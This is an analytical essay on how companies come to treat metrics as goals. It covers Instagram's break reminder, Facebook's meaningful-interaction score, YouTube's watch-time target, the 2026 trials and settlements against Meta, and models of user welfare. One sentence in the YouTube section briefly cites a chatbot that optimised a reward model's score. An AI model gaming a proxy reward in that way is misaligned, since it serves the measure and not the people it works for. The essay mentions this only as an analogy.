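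The engineer in this model never forgets that checks are useful, but the sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, describes officials who do forget what their rules are for. He calls this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". A bureaucracy needs reliable staff, so it encourages devotion to its rules. Officials gradually come to treat the rules as absolute and stop connecting them to any purpose. When a case comes up that the rules weren't designed for, the officials can't adapt, and the habits that usually make the office efficient make it fail.

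Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials held that Balchen couldn't become a citizen because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence. He had spent his time away as a valued member of an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag and in a region the United States had some claim to.

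Merton thought that graded careers encourage this rigidity and that insiders seldom fully notice it. But he was writing about officials with secure jobs who rose by seniority, and he gave examples of the process without measuring it. Technology workers change employers often and compete for promotion, so his description of how a means becomes an end fits them better than his explanation of why it happens.

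Surrogation is a similar idea, in which people treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures. Choi, Hecht and Tayler coined the term in *Lost in Translation* (2012) and ran two experiments on how pay affects it. They paid some participants according to a single measure of a strategic goal, and others according to several measures of the same goal. Surrogation was weaker with several measures. It persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive. It persisted even when they changed the incentive so that maximising the measure cost participants money, a result that self-interest can't explain.

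In a follow-up the next year, Choi and colleagues found that managers surrogated less if they had helped to choose the strategy. Merely taking part in the discussion didn't have the same effect. Paul Black and colleagues later found that people surrogate on a measure simply because they know about it, even when it affects their pay no more than other measures do.

Jeremiah Bentley's experiments suggest that people can come to believe in a metric after they start acting on it. Pay based on one measure led participants to distort their decisions, and this distortion changed what they believed about how the measure affected the outcome. Both effects were smaller when participants could explain their decisions in words. Someone who ships features to earn a bonus tied to time spent in an app might, a year later, sincerely believe that time spent shows how much people value the app. This example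 extrapolates from the experiments, which can't show how long such a belief would last in a company or how many launches it would affect.

Some executives encourage surrogation on purpose. Jeff Reinking and colleagues interviewed 27 executives and middle managers and found that senior management designed dashboards so that staff would treat the measures as the strategy. Lower-level managers thought this improved performance. If the measures are good, a company may benefit when staff don't question them.

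Even a memo that looks like pure surrogation may not reflect what its writer believed. In 2016 Bosworth, then a vice-president at Facebook, wrote a memo that called anything that connects more people more often "de facto good" and added that here "the metrics do tell the true story". Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist of The New York Times, quotes it in a 2018 essay for the Columbia Data Science Institute. After the memo leaked, Bosworth said that he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to provoke discussion.

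The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for a change in what people want. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and the simplified version comes to dominate that person's reasoning. His examples include step counts on fitness trackers, likes on Twitter and citation counts in universities. Nguyen thinks numbers have an advantage because people find them easy to reason with and to justify to others. Everyone in a launch meeting understands "time spent rose by 0.5%" the same way, but they will argue over a claim like "this will make people feel less close to their friends". The harm, in his view, is that people stop working out for themselves what matters and adopt a version that an institution designed for its own purposes.

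These explanations call for different remedies. A manager who has confused time spent with satisfaction might change course after seeing data that distinguishes the two. The same data would do little to sway an engineer whose bonus depends on time spent, or someone who understands the metric but has come to want it to go up for its own sake.

### Instagram's break reminder

In August 2026 George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified about a real decision of this kind at a trial in Oakland, California, where four American states accused Meta of deliberately designing Instagram and Facebook to addict children. He had worked on Instagram's wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, according to *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026). Soon after he joined, he measured teenagers' use of "Take a Break", a tool from 2021 that prompts people to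 pause after they have scrolled for a set time.

Teenagers had to switch the tool on themselves, and hardly any did. Volichenko testified that two or three in every 1,000 regular teenage users used it, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). Stanciuc puts the share who switched it on and then took a break at under 0.165%. An internal document put use at 1.8%, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The figures probably differ because some include everyone who set a reminder and others include only those who acted on it.

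The wellbeing team wanted Instagram to turn the tool on by default, because people are far more likely to use a feature that is already on. The team thought asking for this for all teenagers was unrealistic, so it asked only for the youngest, who would get the reminder when they joined at 13. Volichenko said leaders refused even that. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his explanation for the refusal: "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." The core metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products.

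Managers were also afraid of having to explain a fall in the core metrics. If these dropped sharply, Volichenko told the jury, "multiple levels of leadership will have to report it up" and say why. Managers apparently didn't have to explain low use of the safety tool in the same way. He testified that his manager told him not to worry too much about it, because the team existed partly to protect the company against upcoming lawsuits. Managers could therefore avoid the risk of awkward conversations by leaving the tool as it was instead of approving the default.

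This closely resembles the routine at the invented photo app, but it isn't clearly drift. Leaders who turn something down because of a "tradeoff" have at least noticed that two goals conflict, which suggests they chose knowingly. The manager's remark about lawsuits, if Volichenko remembered it correctly, also suggests that Meta may never have expected the tool to do much for teenagers.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, responded for Meta that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped" and that he wished the company had fixed the tool sooner. Instagram made it the default on teen accounts in late 2024, which in his view made the early figures "entirely moot". The states' lawyer replied that Instagram did this only after the states sued in 2023. Mosseri also objected to the focus on one feature out of many, saying that problems like this have no single solution.

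He also argued that "most teens didn't want it," The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports. Low use of an optional tool is weak evidence for that. Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, conceded that the company knew fewer people would use such tools if they weren't on by default, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. High use since 2024 wouldn't prove that teenagers wanted the reminder either, because many people keep the default setting.

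The choice of metric also mattered in public. When the tool launched, Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. That is consistent with the 1.8% figure. If 20 out of 1,000 teenagers set a reminder and 18 keep it on, then 90% of those who set it have kept it, and 1.8% of all teenagers use it. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few teenagers used the tool.

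Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion on 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict, and agreed to daily time limits and pauses for children (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). It admitted no wrongdoing (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Volichenko had testified under a subpoena from the states, and Meta's lawyer began cross-examining him by establishing that he rarely stayed at a company for more than two years. Mosseri confirmed in his own testimony that few teenagers used the tool and that it stayed optional until 2024, but the account of why leaders refused to change it rests mainly on Volichenko's word.

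## What do the internal records of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube show?

Memos that staff wrote at the time, for colleagues rather than a jury, are better evidence than a witness's memory, especially about decisions where the metric and the stated value conflicted. Facebook has left the most such memos. Instagram's public record is smaller, and executives have had to explain it under cross-examination. YouTube's record comes mostly from its managers' own accounts, in a book and in blog posts.

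### Facebook's change of goal in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the teams building the News Feed would shift their goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them interact more with friends and family. He publicly gave well-being as the reason, citing research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, did people less good than interacting with others. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the change would be good for users and, in the long term, for the business.

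In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz found another reason in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, in which people write about their own lives, had been declining for years despite Facebook's efforts to reverse the decline. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect that video and other professional content was part of the cause.

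Both reasons can be sincere. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. On that view, one change could help both users and the company. Zuckerberg presented the change to the public as a sacrifice. Facebook did give up time spent, but it was also trying to reverse a decline in comments.

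Republican politicians complained to Facebook executives in June 2018 about lost reach. According to Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, the executives gave them a third explanation, that the changes were meant to counter misinformation.

### Points for meaningful interaction

To pursue the new goal, Facebook needed a number for "meaningful". It adopted a points score called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI:

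| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook judged the success of the change by this score, MSI, and arranged the feed to maximise it, so MSI was both a proxy metric and an optimisation target.

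In an invented example, a photo of a newly planted garden gets 60 likes, 10 reactions and 4 significant comments. Another post, demanding that the town tax cyclists, gets 8 likes, 12 reactions, 10 reshares without text and 25 significant comments.

| | Garden photo | Cyclist tax |
|---|---|---|
| Points from likes | 60 | 8 |
| Points from reactions and plain reshares | 50 | 110 |
| Points from significant comments | 120 | 750 |
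| Total | 230 | 868 |

The garden post drew more responses than the cyclist post, 74 against 55, but the cyclist post scores almost four times as many points. If strangers wrote most of its comments, a multiplier might reduce its score. Even if the multiplier halved the score, the cyclist post would still have 434 points.

According to Hagey and Horwitz, the score depended on the kind of response and who gave it, not on whether the comments were friendly. An angry face also counted as a reaction, although Facebook later set its weight to zero.

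The points had a reasonable basis, because writing a comment takes more effort than clicking "like" and so is better evidence that a post mattered to someone. But people also make that effort to tell a stranger that he is wrong.

### Better numbers and worse feeds

The change worked by its own metrics. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the steep fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, which the company cared about a great deal.

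Some of the promised benefits for users also appeared. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. This is roughly what Zuckerberg had said he wanted, so it counts against the view that the 2018 change was purely a cover story. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of giving extra weight to comments and reshares were greater than these gains.

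That summer Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. So the company had a measure closer to its stated value than MSI, and it was getting worse. The size of the decline is unclear, since "many" could mean a tenth of users or most of them. Facebook was also in the news that year over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data. If the surveys had no comparison group, they can't separate the effect of the new ranking from a general drop in users' opinion of Facebook.

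Publishers noticed which posts now did well. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If half of those comments counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 240,000 likes, before multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", while their news videos and their articles about self-care and animals struggled to find an audience.

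Peretti had a commercial interest, because BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Breitbart lost 46% and ABC News 12%. But the example he gave was one of BuzzFeed's successes, so his complaint is harder to dismiss as being about lost reach. Facebook's own data scientists took it seriously and cited his email in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were far too common among reshares.

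Political parties adapted as well. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what parties in several countries had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain said they tried not to rely on harsh attacks, but that "you use what works". Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

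These parties were describing their own behaviour, and they had a reason to blame the algorithm for it. The 80% figure is an estimate by one party's staff. An analysis by the security firm Constella Intelligence found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which would have made debate angrier under any ranking. The stronger evidence is that parties in Poland, Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints to the company whose ranking they were trying to do well in.

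Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The memo writers had raised a narrower concern about what the new score encouraged on Facebook. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, answered more directly that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems.

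### The condition of April 2020

In April 2019 a data scientist on the integrity team proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later traced much of the problem to a part of the ranking formula called *downstream MSI*, which ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

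Suppose a user called Ben has a friend, Rosa, who posts her holiday album and also reshares a stranger's rumour about a vaccine. The software predicts how many points each will earn from Ben, and how many from people further down the chain if he passes it on. With invented numbers:

| | Ben's own response | Further down the chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday album | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Vaccine rumour | 1 | 6 | 7 |

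The downstream points put the rumour at the top of Ben's feed, where his friend's album would otherwise be. Those points come from conversations that Ben may never see, among people he may not know. Such conversations are an odd thing to reward in a feed meant to bring friends and family together.

Early tests showed that reducing the downstream part for civic and health topics cut the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020 and was making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other content. In a memo that April, she reported that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

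Of the documents made public, this one comes closest to recording a metric overriding a stated value. Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for worthwhile interaction. Its researchers had evidence that one component of the score was spreading falsehoods, yet the proposed fix still had to pass a test based on that score. The test was also nearly circular, because if the downstream boost raised MSI at all, removing it would lower MSI. The fix could therefore pass only if the boost had very little effect or if "material" allowed for a sizeable loss.

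The memo is a subordinate's report of a meeting, and it doesn't record how large a loss Zuckerberg would have accepted or what he took MSI to mean. If he saw MSI as a measure of engagement, which is how Hagey and Horwitz read the documents, then he weighed false and divisive content against use of the site and knowingly limited how much use he would give up. If he believed that a fall in MSI was a fall in meaningful interaction, he thought he was protecting the stated value, and the case looks more like surrogation. Either way, he had heard the evidence and the proposal, so he made this decision consciously, whatever had happened to the stated value elsewhere in the company.

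In August 2021, about 16 months after the memo, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the drawbacks of engagement-based metrics had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, thought Facebook had sincerely hoped to bring people closer together but had built something too complex to predict.

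### Instagram's minutes

In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a suit by a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. According to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), he told the jury that he wanted to build apps that create "value in people's lives". He called delivering that value, and a positive experience, the company's "North Star".

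Zuckerberg had earlier told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend". Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, confronted him with internal documents that seemed to contradict this. Reuters reported that they included emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent on the app by double-digit percentages. A 2022 document listed "milestones" for Instagram in which average use rose from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026, an increase of 15%, or about 36 hours a year per user.

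*Takeaways*, a CNN report by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle on the same day in court, describes another document. In it, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that short videos had "driven time to all-time highs" and that his "stretch goal" was to get on track to overtake TikTok in time spent.

Zuckerberg agreed that teams had once had goals for time spent. He said that he decided "at some point" that they shouldn't, and that the company focused on "utility and value" instead. He denied that the milestones were goals, saying, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see."

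His statement to Congress was in the present tense, so goals from 2015 don't disprove it if he had dropped them before he made it. The 2022 milestones are harder to classify, because whether they were forecasts or targets depends on how people responded to a shortfall. If Instagram reached only 42 minutes in 2026 instead of 46, the milestone was a forecast if planners just corrected their spreadsheet, but a target if somebody had to explain the shortfall to the chief executive, whatever the document's heading. The milestones document alone can't settle this, but Volichenko's testimony that leaders had to explain sharp falls in use suggests they were targets.

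Mosseri's note is more awkward for Meta, because he used the word "goal" himself. The goal was a personal ambition, and Zuckerberg may never have assigned it to anyone. But employees usually pay attention to what the head of their product is trying to achieve.

Dropping a team's goal for time spent also wouldn't remove time spent from its launch tests or ranking formula. A team could have "utility" as its official goal and still lose an argument over a feature because the feature reduced minutes of use. Volichenko said roughly this happened with the break reminder, so his account and Zuckerberg's can both be true.

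Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable. He defended it with what he called a "basic assumption", that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. Zuckerberg answered, "I'm not sure what to say to that" (exchange also reported in Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). He accepted that it could be true but didn't think it applied to Instagram.

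It is plausible that people use an app more when they value it, but this doesn't justify treating minutes spent as a measure of value. That inference fails if anything else can also keep people on the app. Duffy and colleagues report that Zuckerberg also described time as a proxy for Instagram's success against competitors. Time is a good measure of that, since a minute on TikTok is a minute away from Instagram, but a company can take users' time from its competitors without making those users any happier.

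Meta's executives also argued that the company and its users have the same interests in the long run. Mosseri testified that profiting from decisions that are bad for people's well-being isn't good for the company over time. Zuckerberg said he didn't care about the next quarter and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience.

### A rule without a metric

Records from the same trial also cover Instagram's rule that users must be at least 13. By an internal estimate from 2015, more than 4 million users were younger than that, equal to 30% of all Americans aged 10 to 12. Until December 2019, new users only had to confirm that they were over 13. Instagram then began asking them for a date of birth, and it began asking existing users in August 2021.

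Other staff studied how well Instagram kept young users. According to a memo described in Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps. Another document stated that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens".

Zuckerberg said that the company had arrived at the right policy after weighing privacy concerns, and that checking ages is hard because many teenagers have no official identification. Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director, gave a different explanation at the later trial in Oakland. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes him as saying that Meta was very good at detecting fake accounts but had "no goals, no metrics" for finding children under 13. If he is right, the rule had the same weakness as the survey question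 at the invented photo app, because everyone agreed with it but nobody had to report a number for it.

Metrics don't explain every disputed decision in these records. Instagram temporarily stopped offering filters that imitate cosmetic surgery after outsiders warned that they could harm girls. Zuckerberg then decided, on grounds of free expression, to allow the filters but not have Instagram recommend them. An employee with two teenage daughters wrote to him that she respected the decision but didn't think it was "the right call". By his account, he was weighing two values, and engagement figures played no part in the decision.

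### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube describes its mission as giving everyone a voice and showing them the world. In its early years, its recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click. Uploaders learned to attract clicks with misleading titles and thumbnails, and a click counted as a view even if the viewer soon stopped watching. So in 2012 YouTube switched its main target from views to watch time.

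Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), explain the reasoning in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. Ranking by clicks tends to promote deceptive videos that people don't finish, so the system ranked videos mainly by expected watch time each time it showed one to a user:

expected watch time = chance of a click × expected minutes watched after a click

Suppose a video with a misleading thumbnail has a 10% chance of being clicked and is then watched for half a minute, while an honest documentary has a 4% chance and is watched for six minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, but ranking by expected watch time puts the documentary first, with 0.24 minutes each time it is shown against 0.05 for the misleading video.

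Cristos Goodrow, who led engineering for YouTube's search and recommendations, writes in the company blog post *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube added watch time to its recommendations. YouTube kept the change because it thought viewers would get more value. As at Facebook in 2018, managers accepted a drop in one metric in favour of another that they believed was closer to what users wanted.

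At the end of 2012 YouTube's leaders set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level then. Watch time had to grow by almost 80% a year to reach it. YouTube met the goal in the autumn of 2016.

Goodrow tells this story in *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book by John Doerr, the investor who brought OKRs to Google. Goodrow imagines someone searching for how to tie a bow tie. One video explains it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not teach the viewer to tie one. Colleagues who worked on Google's search engine wanted to show the short video first, while Goodrow wanted the long one. He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video.

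Those two words make watch time the definition of satisfaction rather than a measure of it. Watch time is good evidence that one comedy is funnier than another, but the one-minute video is still better for somebody who is already late for a wedding. Goodrow may have been exaggerating, but an engineer who took him literally would have no reason to survey viewers.

He also describes YouTube's decision to stop recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by half a percent. The company kept the policy anyway, and within three months watch time had recovered and then risen. A launch rule based only on the first three weeks would have rejected a change that turned out well even for watch time. But an executive chose to tell this success story, in a book that recommends ambitious numerical goals.

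Mark Bergen (2019) interviewed Yonatan Zunger, who left Google in 2016, for Bloomberg's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*. Zunger recalled proposing, before he left, that videos close to breaking YouTube's rules should stay on the site but not appear in recommendations. YouTube rejected the idea, then announced a similar policy in January 2019. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that tackling such problems had been the company's main focus for the previous two years. Zunger's proposal would probably have reduced watch time, but his account doesn't show that YouTube rejected it for that reason.

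YouTube later began using surveys in its recommendations, asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. According to Goodrow's blog post, only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". If people watch a rant for 20 minutes on average and 30% of them rate it highly, it gets 6 valued minutes per viewer. If they watch a lesson for 10 minutes on average and 80% rate it highly, it gets 8, despite having half the watch time.

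Most people never answer the survey, so YouTube trained software to predict their answers, and it checks the predictions against real answers held back from training. This brings the target closer to viewers' stated preferences but adds a new source of error, because the software that ranks videos is now partly optimising another program's prediction of satisfaction, much as the chatbot in the OpenAI experiment optimised a reward model's score.

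### What juries and judges decided in 2026

On 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million. Her lawyers had focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, because federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

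The jurors did not have to decide whether the companies had caused all of Kaley's troubles. The defence pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. After the verdict, Google said the case rested on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform and not a social media site. Meta said teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The judge refused both companies a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July and YouTube planned to, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

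A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before. It found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. This verdict is more relevant to stated values because it concerns a gap between what a company told the public and what it knew. But neither jury had to decide how that gap arose, so a company that never cared about its users could receive the same verdict as one that gradually stopped considering them.

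In August a New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay an additional $567 million. Moon (2026), in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, reports that he ruled Meta a public nuisance. He compared its platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution, and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. He did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that this was because competitors use the same features and he thought restricting only Meta would harm the company. Meta said it would appeal.

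### The settlement and its terms

The August settlement with 47 states ended the Oakland trial before Zuckerberg could testify there, so it produced money and rules but no jury findings. The California Attorney General's Office announced it as a proposal that still needed a court's approval. Its main terms for American users under 18 are:

| Feature | Under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two-hour limit, which only a parent can lift |
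| Night-time use | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Push notifications | None during school hours on weekdays |
| Like counts | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | On unless the user turns it off |
| Order of the feed | Personalised unless the user chooses chronological order |
| Infinite scroll | Unchanged |

The terms that are on by default mostly limit when and how long teenagers can use the apps. The features that hold their attention during those two hours stay much the same unless teenagers change the settings themselves. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay objected that recommendation algorithms remain on by default. His objection is persuasive, given how few teenagers turned on the break reminder when it was optional.

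The two-hour limit also affects only heavy users, so it doesn't stop a team from trying to raise everyone else's use. Instagram's milestone for 2026 was an average of 46 minutes a day across all users. A typical teenager's use could perhaps double from that level without reaching the limit, though teenagers may well spend longer than the average.

The rules on age checks, by contrast, require Meta to be able, within a year, to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with set levels of accuracy, and outsiders will test the results. Béjar thought this part reasonably good because it measures Meta on "effectiveness, not effort". He had said Meta had no metrics in this area, and it now has some that it can't choose for itself. He was more critical of the rest of the agreement, which he said lets Meta define what counts as harm.

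An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations won't bind the company. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, as noting that the auditor's reports will apparently stay confidential. If so, parents and researchers would have to rely on the figures Meta chooses to release, as they did for the break reminder.

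About $12 billion of the $17 billion is guaranteed. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The other $5 billion depends on competitors accepting similar rules and payments. If they do, Meta would also tighten its own limits, including a daily limit of one hour, according to Scientific American. Meta (2026) argued that the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too.

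TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) reports that TikTok will pay $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. She considers its promises about the product weaker than Meta's. She also argues that such deals let states obtain rules that the First Amendment might not allow them to pass as laws, and that the public and young users get no chance to object.

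Texas settled with Meta separately for $1 billion, while Florida is still suing and accused the other states of accepting "peanuts". New Mexico has since won a $25 billion judgment against Meta, but that case is about data privacy and goes back to Cambridge Analytica. The settlement with the states does not resolve the claims of individuals and school districts, around 2,000 of which were pending in March. Any that reach trial could make more of the companies' internal records public.

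## Does more use mean that users are better off?

When Zuckerberg testified that people do more of what is valuable to them, he relied on *revealed preference*, what a person seems to want, judging by what they do. The alternative is *stated preference*, what a person says they want when asked. Economists have generally trusted behaviour more, because survey answers may not predict what people do, and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

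Suppose someone says she wants to read more foreign news and then watches cooking videos all evening. She may have been trying to sound serious, in which case the videos are better evidence of what she wants. But the same viewing time could also mean that she sat down to read the news and got stuck watching videos.

### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of a person scrolling through a feed with the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host takes this as a sign that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

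The person in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each post has a probability *p* of appealing to impulse, and if it does, the person moves on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to leave. A post is worth *v* on average to the reflective side while its interest lasts, and after each post there is a probability *q* that the interest continues. Each post also costs *W*, the value of whatever the person could have been doing instead. Once the interest has run out, further posts are worth nothing, but the person stays until one of them fails to appeal to impulse. On average:

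posts per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the person is glad to see, and the second covers the posts after that. With invented numbers, let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9. The person then sees ten worthwhile posts on an average visit and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform changes only *p*, the pull of each post:

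| Pull of each post (p) | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | None, because the person stops visiting | 0 |

A team that tested each increase in a product's pull on the user would see visits get longer every time, until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull changes, the setting with the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit.

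The team could also have reached 15 posts per visit by keeping the feed interesting for longer. With no pull, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93 does this and increases the benefit from 5 to 7.5. Visits are equally long in both cases, so the platform can't tell from their length whether users stayed because of the pull or because the feed stayed interesting.

The same change often makes posts both more enjoyable and harder to leave. Suppose each increase of 0.1 in the pull also adds 0.04 to the value of a post. The benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as the pull goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when the pull is about 0.9 and visits last nearly 19 posts. A company that checked early on would find that users who made longer visits were happier.

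Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is its users' well-being, so greed doesn't cause the problem in their model. A browser plug-in written by a charity would have the same problem if it reordered the feed using only the user's past activity.

The model also suggests an answer to Zuckerberg's question about why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. In the model, people return as long as a visit is worth anything to them. Return visits therefore show only that the user gets some benefit, and most of that benefit could disappear before the user left. Real users differ, so some would leave earlier, which would warn the company.

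The model's most debatable assumption is that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. People can misjudge themselves even when they reflect, and someone who feels guilty about watching silly videos may still be right to watch them.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for people with what those people said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions and their own, marking which tweets were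 political, and saying whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that could simply be because people choose to follow emotional accounts. Using the followed accounts as a baseline separates the effect of the algorithm from that choice. The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary:

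| Rating | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
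| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD would move a tweet from the median to about the 68th percentile for anger, while a rise of 0.06 SD would move it only to about the 52nd.

That small rise still counts in the algorithm's favour. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, and in this study they also liked its tweets slightly better overall. For political tweets, however, the algorithm showed people tweets they wanted less than those they would have seen in chronological order. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, since a company would want them to come back. Readers were happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

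The researchers then tried ranking by stated preference. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those chosen by Twitter's ranking, and had left readers happier.

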